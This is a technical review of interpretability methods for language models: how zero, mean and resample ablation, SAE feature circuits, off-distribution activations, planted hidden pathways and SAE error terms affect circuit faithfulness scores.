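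Zero is a more natural choice for features than for other components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, point out that there's no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an attention head or an MLP block. An SAE feature is usually zero already, and zeroing it changes nothing on the tokens where it is inactive. The 5% in the example is high compared with Marks and colleagues' residual-stream SAEs, which have 32,768 features each. The average feature in those SAEs is active on only 0.2% to 0.3% of tokens.

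A feature that is off can still be informative. If a plural-noun feature is off at a noun, that is evidence that the noun is singular. Zeroing the feature on "The teachers" removes evidence for "are" and may also add evidence for "is". Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing.

Replacing several features at once causes a further problem because features depend on each other. Suppose one feature is on for singular subjects, another is on for plural subjects, and half the prompts are of each type. Exactly one of the two is on in every prompt. If an experimenter resamples them independently, both are on in a quarter of runs and both are off in another quarter, so half the runs represent the subject as both singular and plural, or as neither. Two mutually exclusive features that are each active on 5% of tokens would both be on for one token in 400 after independent resampling. That is rare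 for a single pair, but an SAE with 32,768 features has over 500 million pairs.

Drawing both values from the same random input prevents this, as long as both features are outside the circuit. If the singular feature is in the circuit, it keeps its true value. When the subject is singular, half of the random draws then turn on the plural feature as well. Mean ablation sets the plural feature to 2 in every run, and no prompt produces that value either.

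*Causal scrubbing* treats shared and separate draws as tests of slightly different hypotheses. By default, it uses one random input for all the unimportant nodes that feed into the same node. Sampling every node separately isn't well defined, because rewriting the model as an equivalent one with different nodes can change the test. An SAE, for example, splits one activation vector into thousands of features without changing the model's output. Sampling those features independently would scramble combinations that stay intact when the whole vector comes from one input.

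### The reference dataset

Means, random draws and fitted constants all depend on a dataset. Suppose a feature for "a verb comes next" has the value 5 at the end of every agreement prompt and is active, also at 5, on 4% of tokens in ordinary text. Its mean over the task prompts is 5, so mean ablation leaves it unchanged, and a circuit benefits from the feature without including it. If the feature is instead replaced with its mean over ordinary text, which is 0.2, a circuit has to include it or detect in some other way that a verb comes next.

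Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny transformer whose correct circuit they knew, because a compiler had written its weights from a program. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation. Conmy and colleagues had tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used or approximated resampling. They compared the results with the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and none of the algorithms fully recovered it. Once Miller and colleagues used resampling to define the correct circuit and adjusted two of the algorithms to work on edges, all three found it perfectly.

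The two circuits explain different things, so neither is wrong. For the indirect object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation if the circuit should explain why the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation if it should explain only which name the model picks. Using a mean over ordinary text would also require the circuit to explain more, without assuming that zero is neutral for every component.

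*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) discusses a more demanding standard, taken from causal scrubbing: setting an irrelevant node to any value it had during pretraining should have little effect. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, so the paper uses mean ablation instead. It calls mean ablation a strictly weaker test, which isn't quite right for sparse features. In the example above, setting the unit to 0 or 8, the only values it takes, could have little effect, while setting it to its mean of 0.4 could still disrupt the model. The paper also reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching between matched prompts, as one would expect if matched prompts leave more of the computation in place.

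Replacing SAE features with their mean over ordinary text can switch on features that were off. A feature that never fires on the task prompts has a task mean of zero, so ablating it to that mean leaves it off. Its mean over ordinary text is slightly above zero, so ablating it to that mean switches it on weakly. An activation that normally has about a hundred active features then has tens of thousands of very weak ones. Thresholds in later layers may filter out each one individually, but together they can have a sizeable effect on any component that sums them.

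### Different scores for one circuit

Miller and colleagues tested several of these choices on the 26-head circuit for indirect objects. Wang and colleagues had obtained their figure of 87% using means over sentences with three different names. When Miller and colleagues used values from single three-name sentences instead, the scores were systematically lower, but the difference was statistically significant only when they ablated nodes, not edges.

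Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one component receives. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores. Ablating edges and taking token positions into account most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described. This gave a median score well above 100%, which is an overshoot rather than a better match. Ablating at all token positions, including those where the circuit is supposed to operate, consistently lowered the scores, and some combinations of choices produced scores below 0.

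The score also rose with the number of sentences Miller and colleagues included in the mean. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per sentence template. The score probably rose because the mean of a few sentences still contains traces of their particular names. Averaging n independent sentences divides the variance by n, so the mean of a small set falls between a value from a single sentence and the mean of a large set. This would also explain why values from single sentences gave lower scores than means.

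If Wang and colleagues had seen a score below 0 or far above 100%, they might have trusted their circuit less or included different edges. Some later work treats the ablation method as part of the claim about a circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), for instance, evaluates a circuit together with a "patching setting" that specifies which activations to replace and where the replacement values come from.

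### Why zero and mean ablation sometimes agree

Li and Subramani's results are more reassuring, because their conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and science questions, from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They then ablated each circuit, left the rest of the model running, and measured the drop in accuracy on the circuit's own task and on the other five. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, the drops under the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, it was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method used to select the neurons.

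An obvious explanation for the contrast is that Li and Subramani ablate only the circuit, while Miller and colleagues ablate everything else. Small differences between replacement values could add up over many nodes. Zero and mean ablation differ by 0.4 for the single feature in the earlier example. A unit that adds a thousand such features would receive 0 under zero ablation and 400 under mean ablation.

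A circuit that works with one kind of replacement value can fail with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests the resulting circuits with counterfactual values. When it switched to mean ablation on a Python documentation completion task, accuracy was zero for a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B, but 92% for a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B. Among circuits from models without the extra training, those that still worked when the replacement values changed generally kept most of the model's edges.

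Li and Subramani's neuron circuits show a similar trend. When they kept only neurons that appeared in at least 75% of a task's examples, rather than 50%, the circuits became 5 to 10 times smaller and the correlations rose above 0.9. But their smaller component circuits had no higher correlations than the larger ones.

But ablating only the circuit can remove a large part of a model. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks. Li and Subramani's circuits for single examples have about 24 components, of which 20 to 24 on average are MLP blocks, so ablating such a circuit removes most of the model's MLP computation. Wang and colleagues instead ablate the 118 heads of GPT-2 small that are outside the circuit and leave the MLPs running.

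The correlation may therefore be high partly because the ablations were so severe that the replacement hardly mattered. If a model gets every answer wrong under both ablations, the drop in accuracy equals its original accuracy both times. Original accuracies ranged from 57% to 100%, and this spread alone would produce a strong correlation. Severity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the correlation was also 0.97 for circuits selected by a second method, which contain a much lower share of MLP blocks in the Gemma models.

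*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found that different replacements gave the same results in a more limited ablation. The paper gives models sums whose answers are all one too high, and the models learn to continue the pattern. Ablating a selected set of attention heads reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary answers to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each example. However, because these accuracies are the lowest and highest possible, they couldn't have revealed smaller differences between the replacements.

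Finer measures reveal differences between ablation methods even when only one component is ablated. When Li and Janson ablated one head or MLP block at a time, the average KL divergence was 0.058 nats under zero ablation, 0.041 under mean ablation and 0.0035 under optimal ablation. Differences this small would rarely change the model's top answer. The number of ablated nodes can't explain the differences, because it was always one.

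The two studies also measured different things. On the indirect object circuit, Miller and colleagues compared means with values from other prompts, while Li and Subramani compared means with zeros. Miller and colleagues looked at the level of one circuit's score, and a correlation can be close to 1 even if every score shifts by the same amount. For one set of neuron circuits, Li and Subramani's results support the same conclusion under zero and mean ablation, but the numbers aren't interchangeable. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 29 points more than ablating another task's circuit under zero ablation, and by 36 points more under mean ablation.

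A cleaner comparison would run both tests on the same circuits with every replacement. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) does part of this for sets of attention heads in two Llama models. Its faithfulness scores varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, keeping only the circuit's heads in the smaller model preserved 57% of its accuracy, and keeping only a comparison set labelled "near-zero" preserved 44%. Removing the same sets reduced accuracy by 35% and 4%. Ablating only the chosen heads therefore separated the two sets far more clearly than ablating all the others.

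The amount of ablation therefore explains part of the disagreement, and the choice of replacements and metrics explains some of the rest. For a circuit as small as the 86-node one, the faithfulness score is more sensitive to the choice of replacements than the complement score, because it depends on replacement values for every active feature outside the circuit rather than for only 86 nodes.

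## When ablation produces activations the model never has

The choice of replacement values also determines what state the model is in during the test. Scoring the 86-node circuit means replacing thousands of features and error terms outside it, so the features inside the circuit receive inputs that no sentence would give them. This is the basis of an argument against trusting faithfulness scores:

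1. A circuit is a claim about what the model computes on ordinary inputs.
2. Ablation puts the model into states that ordinary inputs don't produce.
3. In those states, the output may come from computation that ordinary inputs never trigger.
4. A good score may therefore fail to support the claim.

Low scores are also doubtful, because an unnatural state can break a mechanism that works on ordinary inputs. Requiring activation match would block the argument at step 2, but it is hard to achieve, and achieving it in full would defeat the purpose of the test.

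### Breaking correlations on purpose

Suppose two features, one for "plural subject" and one for "plural verb coming", are always either both on or both off. Recorded activations can't show which of them the model uses to choose "are". To find out, an experimenter has to switch on one without the other, a combination no prompt produces. On this view, ablation is informative because it creates states that ordinary inputs don't.

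SAE features provide direct evidence that observation is a poor substitute for intervention. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how features vary with behaviour generally doesn't determine the effect of intervening on them. They also predicted the effects of ablating single features. Where ablation had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases, while a linear probe trained to predict the behaviour from feature activations was right in only 17–35%, which is worse than guessing.

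An ablation test should not require the model's entire state to be one that some prompt produces, because the experiment would then amount to running the model on that prompt. The test only requires later layers to process the new combination of activations with the same mechanisms they use on ordinary inputs, but according to step 3 of the argument, they might not.

One can also reject step 1 for some claims. If a researcher claims only that a set of features is sufficient to control the output, it doesn't matter whether the model normally works that way. And testing whether later layers are insensitive to a direction requires pushing activations along it, perhaps further than any prompt does. But circuit papers usually claim more than control. For example, "Detect the subject's number, carry it past the clause, promote the matching verb" is a claim about what Pythia-70M does when it processes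 a sentence.

### How far interventions move activations

Grant and colleagues prove that mixing parts of ordinary activations can produce extraordinary ones. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r. Take one activation at the right-hand edge, at (r, 0) from the centre, and one at the top, at (0, r). Patching the first coordinate of the right-hand activation into the top one gives (r, r), and the distance of this point from the centre is

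√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

The patched activation lies well outside the disc, although each of its coordinates has an ordinary value. The proof extends to any number of dimensions. A convex set of activations contains the results of all such patches only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, so that any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others.

The theorem proves that some patches leave the set, but not how many. If activations are spread evenly over the disc and the two activations are drawn at random, only about 9% of patches land outside. Mutually exclusive features, such as the singular and plural ones, are a worse case, because patching one of them leaves both on or both off whenever the two inputs differ in grammatical number. For SAEs, the theorem doesn't quite prove that patching produces unfamiliar activations, because an unfamiliar combination of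 features could in principle produce a familiar activation. In Pythia-70M, 32,768 features describe a vector of 512 numbers, so different combinations can add up to the same vector.

Grant and colleagues tested SAE reconstruction, mean-difference patching and distributed alignment search (DAS). Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. DAS learns directions along which swapping values between prompts changes the output as intended. Grant and colleagues compared the resulting activations with natural ones using earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other. For all three interventions, this distance was larger than the baseline distance among natural activations. They stress that the difference alone doesn't invalidate the methods. Their SAE test also replaced whole activations from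 one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with reconstructions, without ablating any individual feature.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, give figures for SAE reconstructions in two Llama models. They trained a second network to generate realistic activations from random noise, and compared its products with the reconstructions by Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the means and covariances of two sets are:

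| Set compared with real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Activations generated from noise (largest generator) | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The SAE's reconstructions were further from the natural distribution than activations generated from scratch, even though the SAE started from real activations. In a feature circuit, the error terms cancel this divergence, so ablating them brings at least some of it back.

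### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An activation's distance from those the model normally produces matters only if it changes what later layers compute. Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless when it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation. In the simplest case, a weight matrix W is applied to an activation h, and h changes by a vector v with Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change doesn't affect anything computed from the matrix's output. They extend the definition to any later computation ψ by calling v harmless if ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every activation h under study.

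A threshold can also make a divergence harmless. In the earlier example of a unit with a threshold of 2, the feature never takes its mean value of 0.4, but the unit gives the same output at 0.4 as when the feature is off. The fitted constant of 2.3 makes the unit output 0.3, which it never does on ordinary inputs. Whether that matters depends on what the next layers do with 0.3.

Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output during the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three ReLU units. The network answers "A" if the units' outputs sum to more than 0, and each class has two kinds of input. They then used mean-difference patching to try to turn class B inputs into class A ones.

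| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B, first kind, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Class B, second kind, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch changes the answer both times, but for the first kind of input the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which no ordinary input activates. The change is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the network uses this direction to tell the classes apart. Moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations turns off unit 3, and the network no longer answers "A". That mixture is the average of the two class A activations, and its score is exactly 0. Averaging ordinary activations, as mean ablation does, can therefore also remove the property they share.

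A hidden pathway may have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extension of the example, the network can also answer C, which on ordinary inputs requires a context signal of at least 1. After the patch, a signal just over 0.75 is enough. Tests with weaker signals would not reveal this change, and nobody can test every context.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being tested. Researchers use circuits to make claims about both a model's output and what its intermediate layers do. A change that cancels out by the last layer doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it can invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

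### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers already disagreed before these papers about whether hidden pathways matter in real models. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda start from a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden layer holds the three numbers (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

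Suppose the input is 1 and an experimenter patches in values from a run with input 5. Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. The experimenter could instead patch along the diagonal between the first and second numbers. The first number differs by 4 between the two runs, so this patch adds 2 to each of them, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third number, which normally carries the signal, still has its old value.

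Makelov and colleagues then used DAS to find a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They looked in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. They took the patches from prompts with the two names in the opposite order. A reduction above 100% means the average preference between the names reversed.

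| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference, MLP | Reduction, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The three patches give matching results in the residual stream. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero, and the effect disappears when the whole activation comes from the other prompt. The researchers found an even stronger direction of this kind after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead.

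Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects directions that do carry the signal. In the copying network, the third number carries the signal, but part of its direction lies in the space that the output weights ignore. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, and the test would classify the true carrier as an illusion. They add that ordinary activations vary in ignored directions all the time, and that networks do contain the structure such patches reveal.

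They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so a direction could learn just to return one particular answer.

The calculation about the copying network shows that removing the disconnected part can't settle whether a direction is genuine. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the roles in this network depend on the choice of axes. The whole-activation patch is harder to dismiss. It replaces the MLP's activation with one from a real prompt that has the names in the other order, and the model's preference doesn't move towards the other name at all. The MLP might still contain two signals about name order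 that always cancel, and a patch along one direction would then separate them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but think it unlikely. Even if it does, the MLP as a whole doesn't pass name order on to the answer on ordinary inputs. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what is being claimed, since Wu and colleagues are interested in what the network's structure can do as well as what it normally does.

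### Planting hidden pathways

In an unmodified model, nobody knows which successful interventions used a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. The main tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

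Each planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to an MLP and u is a chosen direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the unit outputs zero on all of them. An intervention that raises u·x above b activates the unit. Liu and Chen then repeat each intervention with the planted pathways switched off. If an intervention that succeeded before now gives a different answer, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

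An altered activation's distance from natural ones did not reliably show whether a success came from the wrong mechanism. Detection was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat approximation of nearby natural activations both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. On agreement, neither exceeded 0.62. Successes through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, perhaps because a small change to the activation is enough to trigger a planted pathway while the real mechanism needs a larger one. Reversing the score wouldn't give a reliable detector either, since the relationship differs between tasks and models.

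This is a problem for treating activation match as a simple distance requirement, because a test can keep activations close to ordinary ones at the point of intervention and still produce its result through the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen's alternative looks at what happens afterwards. For each later MLP neuron, they record the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts with the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding every later neuron within its range, and measure how much of the preference for the answer disappears:

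hidden-pathway contribution = preference lost / typical preference on ordinary prompts

If an intervention gives a logit difference of 3, the restricted run gives 0.5 and the typical difference is 2.5, the contribution is (3 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1. Divergence that has no effect on later layers gets a score of 0, because it doesn't change the neurons being held in range.

The test's success depended on how the pathway affected the output. Three of the four types of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, either through new units or by driving existing neurons harder. AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 for these, but Liu and Chen treat the result as a sanity check because holding neurons in range nearly undoes the pathway they planted. In the fourth type, 128 neurons each stay within their usual range and only their combination is unusual. AUROC for this type was only 0.39 to 0.70 on the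 three larger models. First moving the activity towards similar natural activity raised it to 0.73–0.85 on both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen, but didn't help enough on the gender task in Qwen (0.48) or GPT-2 (0.57).

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring, though limited. With standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task depended on out-of-range activity by more than one typical preference. Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that had to avoid the best direction and one or more of the main components of the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded 2,232 times when it had to avoid only one component, and none of these successes depended on out-of-range activity. This is consistent with a real signal that extends beyond a few directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 agreement successes did depend on such activity when the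 search excluded one main component. These successes may involve hidden pathways, but this is unconfirmed because no one knows the true mechanism, and later layers may have compensated for the restriction.

The low rates are also weak evidence about how often ablation produces unusual combinations of ordinary values. When Liu and Chen applied the same cutoff to the planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the three visible types but at most 2.6% of the fourth type.

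### Keeping interventions close to natural activity

Optimisation makes hidden pathways a greater risk. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the three visible types of pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the gender task came mainly from the planted units. Gradient descent had settled on a shortcut instead of the model's own mechanism. Optimal ablation also uses gradient descent to choose replacement values, without requiring that the model ever produce them. Its low loss is therefore weaker evidence about the model's natural computation than it first appears, although optimising a constant allows far less freedom than optimising a direction that transfers information between prompts.

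Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, when training DAS. Suppose an intervention is meant to produce the state "plural subject, present tense". They average natural activations from prompts that have both properties and call the result h*. The loss for an altered activation ĥ is

½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

so it rewards landing near h* and pointing in the same direction. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small weights on this penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without reducing accuracy. A modified version, restricted to the directions that carry the variables, reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 in an artificial classification task. It also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

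The penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that no hidden pathway is active. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this second limit is serious. The modified version has only been tried in artificial settings. The method also needs enough natural examples with the right combination of properties, which don't exist if the purpose of the experiment is to separate properties that always occur together. Unlike zero ablation and mean ablation, it also requires training an intervention.

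A penalty on later activity targets the problem better. Liu and Chen added one to DAS in GPT-2, penalising neurons whose activity departed from natural patterns. On the gender task, with the visible types of pathway, the share of successes that came mainly from planted units fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS couldn't use the genuine signal, 92–100% of its remaining successes still came through planted pathways. The penalty can therefore steer a search towards the real mechanism when that mechanism is available, but it doesn't prevent misleading successes when the search is in the wrong place.

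### Evidence from SAE features

None of the hidden-pathway experiments ablates SAE features. The direct evidence on features is about whether unusual combinations behave like real activations. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, took real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and replaced their active features with others. They then moved other real activations towards these synthetic ones in small steps. The model's final layer changes little at first and then abruptly, so they recorded the step with the steepest change:

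| Target of the movement | Average step of steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Synthetic, features matched for how often they are active | 49.6 |
| Synthetic, features also matched for the angles between them | 43.5 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The model responded to synthetic activations built from loosely matched SAE features almost as it did to random points. Matching the angles between features removed most of the difference from real activations. Real activations are also surrounded by plateaus, regions in which small changes barely affect the final layer. Even with the angles matched, the plateaus around synthetic activations were less pronounced, and the SAE's reconstruction error explained little of this.

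Ablation outside a circuit also creates new combinations of features, which may make the model more sensitive to small errors than usual. This is an inference from an experiment in which Giglemiani and colleagues replaced the active features with unrelated ones. Replacing features with values from unrelated text is closer to that experiment than mean ablation over task prompts, which keeps whatever those prompts share.

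*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives a geometric reason to expect that changing a single feature will produce activations the model never has. If a concept lies on a curved surface and each feature covers one patch of it, changing one feature pushes the activation off the surface instead of along it. For instance, a model might store the months as points on a circle, with a few neighbouring features active for each. Zeroing one of the features for March could then move the activation inside the circle, where no point represents a month.

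Luo and colleagues found evidence that such departures affect output. They strengthened 500 randomly chosen SAE features in Llama 8B, then used their generator to move the resulting activations back towards natural ones. The text became more fluent and expressed the intended concept just as strongly. Strengthening a feature often means adding a vector as long as the activation, so the result may overstate the damage from setting one feature to zero. However, a faithfulness test ablates features throughout the model at once.

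The dispute over MLP directions applies less readily to SAE features. Makelov and colleagues worked with the neurons inside the MLP, where at least three quarters of all dimensions have no effect on the next weight matrix's output. Marks and colleagues applied their SAEs to the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks and to the residual stream. When Makelov and colleagues checked the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they found no directions that leave all later components unaffected. Also, unlike a DAS direction, an SAE feature isn't trained to change a particular answer. Selecting features by their effect on the answer reintroduces some of that optimization, but only within a fixed dictionary.

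Researchers could adapt Liu and Chen's test to feature circuits. They would record the range of each circuit feature on ordinary prompts with the same answer, ablate everything else, and then repeat the run with the circuit's features held within those ranges. A large drop in the faithfulness score would mean that the circuit had relied on activity it doesn't normally have. A stable score would not rule out unusual combinations of ordinary values, which resampling features separately can easily create.

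## The part of the activation the autoencoder misses

The features leave out the error term, but it still reaches the later layers and can affect the output. Anyone testing a feature circuit therefore has to decide what to do with it, and that decision alone can raise a poor circuit's score to a perfect one.

### Three treatments of the error

Experimenters can set the error to zero, so that later layers receive only the reconstruction. All information then has to pass through features, but the model being tested no longer behaves quite like the original. They can instead freeze the error by recording it on the clean input and adding the same vector back in every later run. Or they can treat the error as a node, as Marks and colleagues do, and ablate it whenever it falls outside the circuit.

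Suppose an SAE has captured only a third of the signal for the subject's number. On "The teacher", where m is −3, a number feature contributes −1 and the error contributes −2. Both contributions average 0 over the dataset. A researcher proposes a circuit that consists of the feature, with or without the error node:

| Treatment of the error | m with only the circuit kept | m with only the circuit ablated |
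|---|---|---|
| Dropped | −1 | 0 |
| Frozen at its clean value | −3 | −2 |
| Node outside the circuit | −1 | −2 |
| Node inside the circuit | −3 | 0 |

With the error frozen, m is −3, as in the intact model, but two thirds of that preference comes from the error vector, which was recorded while the model was processing "teacher". The faithfulness score is still 1, as if the feature accounted for all of it, whether the empty circuit's errors are ablated or frozen. If they are ablated, m(∅) is 0 and the score is −3 / −3 = 1. If they are frozen, m(∅) is −2 and the score is (−3 + 2) / (−3 + 2) = 1.

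Dropping the error can also produce a misleading faithfulness score of 1. The feature alone gives −1, a third of the intact model's −3. But if a researcher measures m(M) with the reconstruction already substituted for the activation, m(M) is also −1, which makes the score 1.

The control for frozen errors is to keep them and ablate the features. In the example, m is still −2, so the errors alone produce most of the preference. If the behaviour disappears, the errors can't produce it alone, but it may still depend on them. For example, a later unit might respond only when the total signal is stronger than 2.5. If the feature supplies 1 and the error 2, neither is enough alone, and ablating either one destroys the behaviour. A full test therefore needs both controls, one that ablates the features and one that ablates the errors.

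Freezing the errors also differs from recomputing them during the run. If the experimenter ablates a number feature in an early layer and recomputes the later errors, those errors lose any information that came from the feature. Frozen errors still contain that information. Freezing therefore makes it easier to show that a few features are sufficient for the behaviour, but harder to show that they are necessary.

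### Removing the errors and removing the features

In the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, errors account for 1–15% of the variance in the activations. But removing the residual-stream errors from their agreement circuits severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest score that a circuit of any size could reach. Removing the errors of the MLP and attention outputs did less damage. One likely reason is that a residual-stream vector contains everything the earlier layers have passed on, while an MLP or attention output is only one addition to it.

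Small losses can also build up. If six successive reconstructions each preserved 90% of some signal, only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, would remain. Variance measures the size of what is missing but not how much the task depends on it.

For the opposite control, the complement scores, Marks and colleagues left all the errors in place and ablated a few circuit nodes, which still eliminated the model's performance. The errors therefore can't do the task by themselves, so the features belong in the explanation. The two results suggest that the behaviour depends on features and errors jointly, as in the threshold example.

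Error nodes also make circuits look smaller than they are. Ten error nodes in Pythia-70M can pass on 5,120 uninterpreted numbers, while ten feature nodes pass on ten, so Marks and colleagues don't think circuits with error nodes can be fairly compared to neuron circuits. They noticed that error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using this share to measure an SAE's quality.

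The errors can be much larger in bigger models. Li and Subramani inserted SAEs with about 100 active features per token after all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. On their task prompts, the unexplained share of the variance ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. Two differences besides model size could also explain the larger errors. These SAEs have about 7 features per dimension of the activation, compared with 64 in Marks and colleagues' SAEs, and the text was different.

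Li and Subramani froze the errors at their clean values, so their ablations serve as the strict version of the control. Ablating a task's own feature circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55–72% of it on three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26–31%. The frozen errors did not preserve these behaviours, even where they accounted for more than half the variance.

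Li and Subramani's result for indirect objects shows how easily this control can mislead. Ablating the 256 features that most examples had in common left accuracy at 100%, which could mean that the frozen errors or some other features were supplying the name. They then ablated the top 10% of features for each example, and the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. The second ablation was drastic, covering one to three thousand features per example, but it does show that the errors alone are not enough to produce the answer.

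### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

SAE errors can disrupt a model more than random noise of the same size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities significantly more, and their errors became known as "pathological".

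The comparison depends on how the random vector is chosen. A vector in a random direction in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream is spread evenly over all dimensions. If the model were sensitive to only 100 of them, about 13% of the vector's squared length would lie in those 100. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and so would an error made of real features that the autoencoder missed.

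Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore built more realistic baselines. An earlier attempt had moved each activation towards another one, but this subtracts part of the original activation, and the subtraction has a strong effect of its own. They instead took the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled it to the length of the SAE error and added it to the original activation. They confirmed Gurnee's result for noise spread evenly across all directions. But the KL divergence caused by the reconstruction was generally not unusual compared with the new baselines, and at layer 6 it was nearly the same. The comparison varied considerably between layers, and they could not explain why.

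Giglemiani and colleagues found a compatible result when they used reconstructions as targets in their step-by-step experiment. The steepest change came at step 41.5 on average, close to the 41.1 for real activations. When they scaled the steps to the distance from the target, the gap was slightly wider (53.3 against 51.6). They take this as a sign that the SAE loses some information.

The new baselines show that the errors aren't uniquely harmful, but the reconstruction still changes the model's output just as much. The errors disturb the model about as much as a real difference between two activations does, which is also what one would expect if the SAE were missing things that the model uses.

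### Structure in the errors

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. For SAEs trained on two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a linear map from each activation to its error vector on 150,000 activations and tested it on about 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Predicting only the error's squared length was easier, with 70–95% of the variance explained.

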